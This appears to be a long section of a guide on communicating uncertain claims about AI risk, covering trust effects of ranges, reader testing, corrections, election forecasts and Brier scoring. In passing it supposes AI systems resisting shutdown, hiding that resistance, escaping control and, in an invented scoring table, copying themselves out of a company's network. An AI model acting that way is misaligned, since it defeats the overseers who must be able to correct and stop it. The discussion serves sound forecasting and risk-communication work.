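These figures count broadened claims, which aren't necessarily outright errors. A model that changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" was counted as broadening the claim, though many readers would accept that change. Broadening the dulaglutide result is more serious because a doctor might act on the broader claim.

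Newer models generally did worse than older ones in this test, but the newest dated from early 2025, so the results can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. GPT-5.5 handled probability words consistently in tests by Petridis and colleagues, which is encouraging, but a model that interprets "20%" correctly can still leave out the condition attached to it.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. This cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot can't change this setting, but a writer can make it less likely that a summary drops her conditions by writing short sentences that each contain their own condition.

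### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers sometimes leave out qualifications because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Whether it does depends largely on how they express the uncertainty.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence explaining that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. The effects are in standard deviations,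 and negative ones mean less trust:

| Study | What people saw besides the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues | Range | −0.15 | No clear effect |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues | Range | −0.11 | No clear effect |
| Kerr and colleagues | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |

If half the people who see a plain figure rate it as trustworthy, an effect of −0.15 would reduce that share to about 44%, and an effect of −0.55 would reduce it to about 29%. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since people who see the qualified figure learn that the number is less certain than it would otherwise look.

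Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a range in a live article on the BBC News website. Among 1,531 readers surveyed, those who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

Those studies concern present facts, but a second experiment by Kerr and colleagues tested a forecast. They gave British participants a projection of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week, and some also saw the range, 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range had no clear effect on trust in the number or its source. But they also cite a study in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw one number.

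Giving a range can even increase trust in scientists. For *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues asked 1,174 American adults to read a prediction about sea level. Some read that the sea would rise about four feet, and others that it could also rise by as little as one foot or as much as seven. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who saw both extremes. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust in this way.

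The gain in trust disappeared when Howe and colleagues added that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". High trust was then 4.9 percentage points less common than among people who read only the single estimate.

Recent reviews find that communicating uncertainty has small average effects on trust and credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies showed no clear effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations), but reporting disagreement among experts lowered it slightly (by 0.12). Writers on AI risk often have to report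 such disagreement, and can expect to lose a little credibility when they do.

Hiding uncertainty also has a drawback, because it can lead to a greater loss of trust if the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Charlotte Dries and colleagues had 800 people read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When the evidence later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

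So the fear of losing trust is justified mainly for vague admissions of uncertainty. "There is considerable uncertainty around this estimate" reduces trust more than "5–25%" does and gives readers less information.

### Making the qualification hard to cut

The best place for a qualification is in the same clause as the number, just as the ranges that Wintle and colleagues tested worked best right after the phrase. Adding "estimated" isn't enough, however. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure as certain as people who read "116,000". The podcast's sentence about METR needs only the word "software": "AI models today have a 50% chance of completing a *software* task that would take an expert an hour."

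Writers should also draft the headline themselves. The trial by Adams and colleagues suggests that this helps a little, since news headlines somewhat followed the press releases, even though sub-editors usually write the headlines. The trial's careful headlines used words such as "may" and "might", which are too vague to convey a probability. A better choice is a number that remains true when the headline is shortened. In the worked example, that number is the 12%, because it doesn't depend on a condition.

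There is much less evidence about charts. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women looked at a line graph about breast cancer screening. A confidence interval on the graph confused the less educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, while the more educated groups wanted it included. This is a reason to explain the interval in words on the chart rather than remove it. The band on METR's graph shows why the explanation should also cover what the interval leaves out. METR now prints its warning about measurements above 16 hours with the graph, where people who copy the graph may also copy the warning.

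Finally, the writer can list what the result does not show. METR did this in its 2025 study of developer productivity, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. It would have been easy to conclude that AI makes programmers slower, so METR published a table of claims for which it had no evidence. In paraphrase:

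| METR did not show that | Because |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up most software developers | These developers and projects don't represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other fields | The study covered only software development |
| AI will fail to speed up these developers in the near future | Progress is hard to predict and has been fast |
| No better use of existing AI would have sped them up | The tools may not have got the best out of the models |

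Each row describes a mistake that a reader might make, which is more useful than a general caveat like "more research is needed". A journalist can check a draft against the table in a minute. Nobody seems to have tested whether such tables reduce misreporting, and the studies of press releases suggest that many journalists would ignore one, so a report with a table still needs a careful headline.

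### A press release for the worked example

The writer could offer the headline "Researcher sees 12% chance of people losing control of AI by 2040." If a sub-editor cuts it to "12% chance of people losing control of AI", the headline loses the date but still gives the researcher's overall estimate.

Governments need the two conditional figures more than the 12%, so the opening sentence should include them: "One researcher estimates about a 12% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040, with a 20% chance if AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2030, which she thinks is as likely as not, and a 4% chance if they aren't."

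The next paragraph could correct the most likely mistakes: "This is a personal judgement, and she would consider anything from 5% to 25% reasonable. Other well-informed people give figures from 2% to over 90%, so her estimate does not show that experts agree. She thinks banning automated AI research would leave the risk at about 8%, not cut it to 4%."

If she adds a chart, it could have two bars, with "If AI does most AI research by the end of 2030: 20%" printed inside one and "If it doesn't: 4%" inside the other. The condition will then stay in the picture even if someone crops it to show only the 20% bar.

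## Testing the wording, correcting misreadings and judging the claim afterwards

Writers are poor judges of how strangers will read their sentences. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences aloud and convey one particular meaning of each. The speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. Rather than rely on their own judgement, writers can try a draft on a few readers before publishing it.

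### A test with three questions

The readers should see only what most of the audience will see, which is usually a headline and a paragraph, or a chart. The tester then takes the text away and asks three questions, in this order, because the later ones give away the event and the date:

| Question | Misreading it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How would you explain the claim to a friend? | The reader has lost the condition, the date or the owner |
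| How probable does the writer think it is that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040? | The reader takes a bound for an estimate, or a possibility for an expectation |
| What would have to happen for you to say that the writer was wrong? | The reader takes a probability for a yes or no |

Suppose 40 people read "There is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040 if AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030", and 12 of them leave out the condition when they explain it. That is 30%, with a rough 95% margin of error of

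1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.14.

Among all readers like these, between 16% and 44% would probably drop the condition. The team then shows 40 different people a version that starts with the condition and gives both branches, and only 4 of them drop it. The error rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, and the margin of error for that difference is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.17.

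The real improvement is therefore between 3 and 37 points. If 8 people had dropped the condition instead of 4, the improvement would have been 10 points, plus or minus 19, which chance could explain. A team would need about 290 readers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%. Few teams will test that many readers, and they don't need to. If two wordings are equally accurate and long, it makes sense to use the one that fewer people misread, even when the difference is uncertain.

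Much smaller tests are useful for finding errors, though not for measuring how common they are. If 30% of readers make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of five test readers makes it is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If 10% make it, the chance is 41%. The five should not be colleagues who already know what the writer means.

Drug companies in the European Union must test their package leaflets on readers. The official guideline describes interviews with about 20 people in two rounds of ten. It counts a leaflet as satisfactory if 90% of readers can find a piece of information and 90% of those can show they understand it, which is 81% overall. By that standard, the first wording above, at 70%, would fail and the second, at 90%, would pass.

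Readers who understand a claim can still distort it when they pass it on. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way. A team can test for this by giving one reader's explanation to a second reader and asking the second the same questions. It can then add any mistakes to a list of common misreadings beside the claim, like the one METR prints with its graph.

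### Correcting a misreading that has spread

Suppose that in 2028 the writer in the worked example raises her probability that AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2030 from 50% to 60%, and changes nothing else. A newspaper finds the 20% in her new article, compares it with her old 12%, and reports that she has nearly doubled her estimate of the risk. Her correction should carry a date and compare figures of the same kind:

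| Estimate | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control by the end of 2040 | 12% | 14% |
| The same, if AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| The same, if they don't | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that they do | 50% | 60% |

Readers can see from the table that the 20% is two years old and that her overall estimate has risen by about two points. She should also change the original article, because people will keep reaching it through old links, and note there what she changed and when. The AI Futures Project did all of this in January 2026, and later put a line at the top of its correction pointing to its newer forecasts.

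Research on corrections is somewhat encouraging, though most of it concerns false facts rather than misquoted forecasts. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson. The writer should therefore explain what the 20% is when she denies that she raised her estimate to it, so that readers have something to put in place of the mistake.

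In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't remove it. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They found almost no sign that repeating an error to correct it strengthens belief in it, a fear that leads some writers to avoid corrections.

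The bigger limit on a correction is probably how many people it reaches. If it reaches a quarter of the people who saw the error and convinces 60% of those, 85% are no better informed. It is therefore worth asking the newspaper to change its own article, and testing the wording before publication is a better use of time than correcting misreadings afterwards.

### Hits, misses and the edge of a range

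Once people know what happened, they judge a forecast by rules that its author may not expect. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% chance that the water would reach 4–7 km, and geologist B gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. The two forecasts are compatible. Participants then learned the actual distance and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct):

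| Actual distance | A: 50% chance of 4–7 km | B: 90% chance of 2–9 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 3 km | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 km | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 9 km | 2.8 | 6.2 |

People gave B full credit for outcomes at the edge of its range but marked A down for missing by one kilometre, although A had given even odds of a miss. In another experiment, the narrower forecast also had the better central estimate, and people still rated it as less correct.

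Before the event, people can instead prefer the forecaster who gives a narrow range. When the geologists gave ranges without probabilities, 88% of participants thought the one with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought he used more advanced models. Forecasters therefore have a reason to publish a narrow range if they want to impress people before the event, but a wide one if they want to look right afterwards.

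Vague words are even safer for the forecaster's reputation. Norwegian students read that experts expected a lake to rise by 20–60 cm, and filled in how far one expert would say it "can" rise. Most wrote 60 cm. When the water rose by 70 cm, a group of these students still rated the "can" forecast 5.7 out of 7. Teigen and colleagues note that little is known about how people judge a single limit, such as "at least 4 km".

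Directionality also affects how people judge a claim once the outcome is known. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, Teigen (2025) recalled a question about two forecasters. A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and B said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought that B had the higher probability in mind. A second group learned that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them judged A to be more right. Most of them favoured the forecaster who seemed to think the event less likely, because "possible" points towards the event, whereas "not quite certain" points away from it.

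A badly chosen word may hurt a forecaster's credibility only after the event. Forecasters who use numbers alone keep more credibility when an "unlikely" event happens, but Jenkins and colleagues found that adding a number after the word helps little. In one of their experiments, 291 people read a volcanologist's estimate of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km, and then learned that it had gone that far. Before they learned the outcome, the format of the estimate made no reliable difference to how credible they found the volcanologist. Afterwards, they found the volcanologist significantly less credible if the estimate was "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than if it was "20% likelihood" alone.

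### The 2016 American election

On 8 November 2016, Donald Trump won an election that every well-known statistical forecast had expected Hillary Clinton to win. But the forecasts differed enormously in how sure they were:

| Forecaster | Final chance of a Trump victory |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's website | 29% |
| New York Times | 15% |
| Votamatic | 12% |
| HuffPost | 2% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | Under 1% |

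Quanta Magazine (2016) described Silver and Princeton's Sam Wang on Election Day as the two extremes, and reported that Silver had called very high estimates for Clinton "not defensible". The New York Times (2016) gave Clinton a 15% chance of losing and said this was about the same as the chance that a professional kicker misses a 37-yard field goal, which does happen.

Public commentary on the 2016 election forecasts made few such distinctions. Pundits proclaimed "the death of data", according to the Harvard Gazette (2017). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report 2016 election polls were generally correct* called predictions "utterly wrong", citing forecasts that gave Clinton anywhere from a 71% to a 99% chance of winning. Even Votamatic's forecaster, who had given Trump a 12% chance, wrote "My forecast was wrong" in *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016).

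The polls behind the forecasts failed less badly than people thought. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) found that national polls gave Clinton a lead of about 3 points, and she won the popular vote by 2. But state polls in the Upper Midwest underestimated Trump, who won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

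A single result is still some evidence about the forecasts. Silver had given Trump a 29% chance of winning and Wang had given him at most 1%, so Trump's victory favours Silver's forecast over Wang's by at least 29 to 1. It favours Silver's over the New York Times's by only about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. So it was reasonable to conclude that 99% for Clinton had been far too confident, but not that 71% had been wrong. Wang traced the problem to his assumption about how far the state polls might all err in the same direction. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) reported that he had underestimated this by a factor of five.

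Many readers had probably misunderstood the numbers before the votes came in. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read the same forecast expressed as an 87% chance of winning. On average, the first group expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while the second expected 64.6%, a landslide. The second group also put her chance of winning at only 70%, though they had just read that it was 87%.

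This is partly because people confused the candidate's vote share with her likelihood of winning. When Westwood and colleagues asked for each separately, 38% gave the same number for both. Printing both figures only reduced this to 34%, and adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference. Someone testing a percentage can likewise ask readers separately for two quantities they might confuse, such as the chance of losing control of AI and the share of experts who expect it.

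Such forecasts may also change what people do. In a game where voting cost $1 and each member of the winning team gained $2, participants voted less often as their team's chance of winning moved away from 50%, with a 20-point shift lowering voting by about 3.4%. We can't conclude from a game that forecasts made Clinton lose the election, but the forecaster who had given her a 98% chance of winning later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such numbers to the general public was "at best a disservice".

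Abandoning probabilities would not have helped much, because commentators would still have said that Clinton was sure to win. Cautious forecasters also face criticism. In 2024 Silver put the race at 50–50, and a critic called that the year the forecasters "gave up". *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) replies that nobody accuses bookmakers of giving up when they offer even odds on two teams that seem evenly matched.

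### How to score fairly

Counting right and wrong calls is a poor way to judge probabilities. By that method, Wang was the best of the 2016 forecasters that BuzzFeed News examined, because he called 46 states correctly and Silver called 45. A better measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, had the best Brier score for the states.

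The table scores an invented forecaster's predictions for one year:

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system completes a month-long software project | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A large AI company delays a model for safety reasons | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Parliament passes a law on AI testing | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| A court bans an AI product | 20% | No | 0.04 |
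| An AI system copies itself out of a company's network | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| If Parliament passes the law, a company breaks it within six months | 60% | Void | – |

The average for the five forecasts that count is 1.14 / 5, or 0.23, barely better than always saying 50%. More than two-thirds of the total comes from one event she had thought improbable. One surprise in five forecasts could easily be bad luck, so she would need a much longer list to judge whether her probabilities were any good.

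The last forecast is void because no law passed, so nobody can say how companies would have responded to one. Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* also throws out forecasts whose condition failed. Under this rule, an author could avoid ever being marked wrong by attaching unlikely conditions to every forecast. Publishing the probability of each condition prevents this, because readers can score that probability instead. Giving a forecast for both branches also helps, because either the 20% or the 4% in the worked example will still apply whatever happens by the end of 2030.

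Bounds need a different rule, because only a value on the wrong side of the limit counts against them. If an author says that each of her bounds has a 90% chance of holding, about one in ten should fail, and a perfect record would suggest that she sets them too loosely. No single event can show that a bound on a probability is wrong. But if she says that each of 50 unrelated events has "at least a 10% chance" and none of them happens, some of those bounds are probably too high, because if they were all right, the chance of that would be at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

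Collecting enough results to check whether probability forecasts are well calibrated can take a very long time. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue this about US presidential elections, which happen every four years, in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. The 50 states don't provide 50 separate tests, because polling errors in one state tend to recur in others. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) argue that when calibration is this hard to check, incentives can influence how much uncertainty forecasters report.

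### Are claims about AI risk unfalsifiable?

The loss of control in the worked example can happen at most once, so critics can object that fair scoring never lets anyone show that the example's author was wrong. If people still control AI at the end of 2040, she can point to the 88% chance she gave that outcome, and if they don't, there may be nobody left to assess her forecast.

This objection is largely correct for small probabilities, but much less so for large ones. If people keep control, the result favours a sceptic who put the risk at 1% over her by 0.99 / 0.88, or 1.125 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Somebody who put the risk at 90% takes a real risk of being discredited, because they gave only a 10% chance to people keeping control, and the same result would favour the sceptic over them by about 10 to 1.

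Some claims are also impossible to judge because their wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A writer can prevent this by defining the event precisely.

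The best reply to the objection is to name early signs, with dates, before anyone knows whether they will appear. The writer has already named one, since she will halve her estimates if isolated tests find no AI systems resisting shutdown by the end of 2030. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that the tests will find some resistance. Her overall estimate would then be 6% if they don't, and since the two cases have to average out to the 12% she holds today, it must be 14% if they do:

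0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 6% = 12%.

Finding resistance would raise her estimate only slightly, because she already expects to find it, while finding none would halve her estimate. If she had planned to raise her estimate to 30% after finding resistance and leave it at 12% after finding none, her critics could have shown that her numbers were inconsistent.

Early signs don't settle every dispute, because a critic may agree that an AI system resisted shutdown in a laboratory but deny that this makes a catastrophe any more likely. And if the tests find nothing, the writer might say that the systems were hiding their resistance. If she believes that, the negative result doesn't count against her view, and she should have chosen a different test. Several signs with near dates would be better than one, because people could score them as a group and see whether her view of AI is more accurate than the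 sceptic's, though this would still not measure the 12% directly.

### The finished statement

The worked example began as a private note and then as a single sentence about a 20% chance. The published version opens with the overall figure, since readers who see only the two branches would have to calculate it themselves:

"I think there is about a 12% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040, and about an 88% chance that they don't. Losing control here means that AI systems pursue aims their developers reject, and nobody can stop them.

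"If AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2030, which I think is as likely as not, I put the chance at 20%. If they aren't, I put it at 4%, mainly because that would probably mean AI had proved harder to build. If governments banned automated AI research, I think the risk would be about 8%, because some companies might do it in secret."

"These figures are my personal judgement. They don't come from a model, and they aren't my employer's view. I consider anything from 5% to 25% reasonable for the overall figure. There is little direct evidence because people have never lost control of AI. Other well-informed people give figures from 2% to over 90%.

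"I think there is a 75% chance that, by the end of 2030, researchers will find more capable AI systems resisting shutdown in isolated tests run without the usual safeguards. If they run such tests and find no resistance, I will halve my estimates. I will accept the published judgement of an outside evaluator such as METR on whether AI systems are doing most AI research by then."
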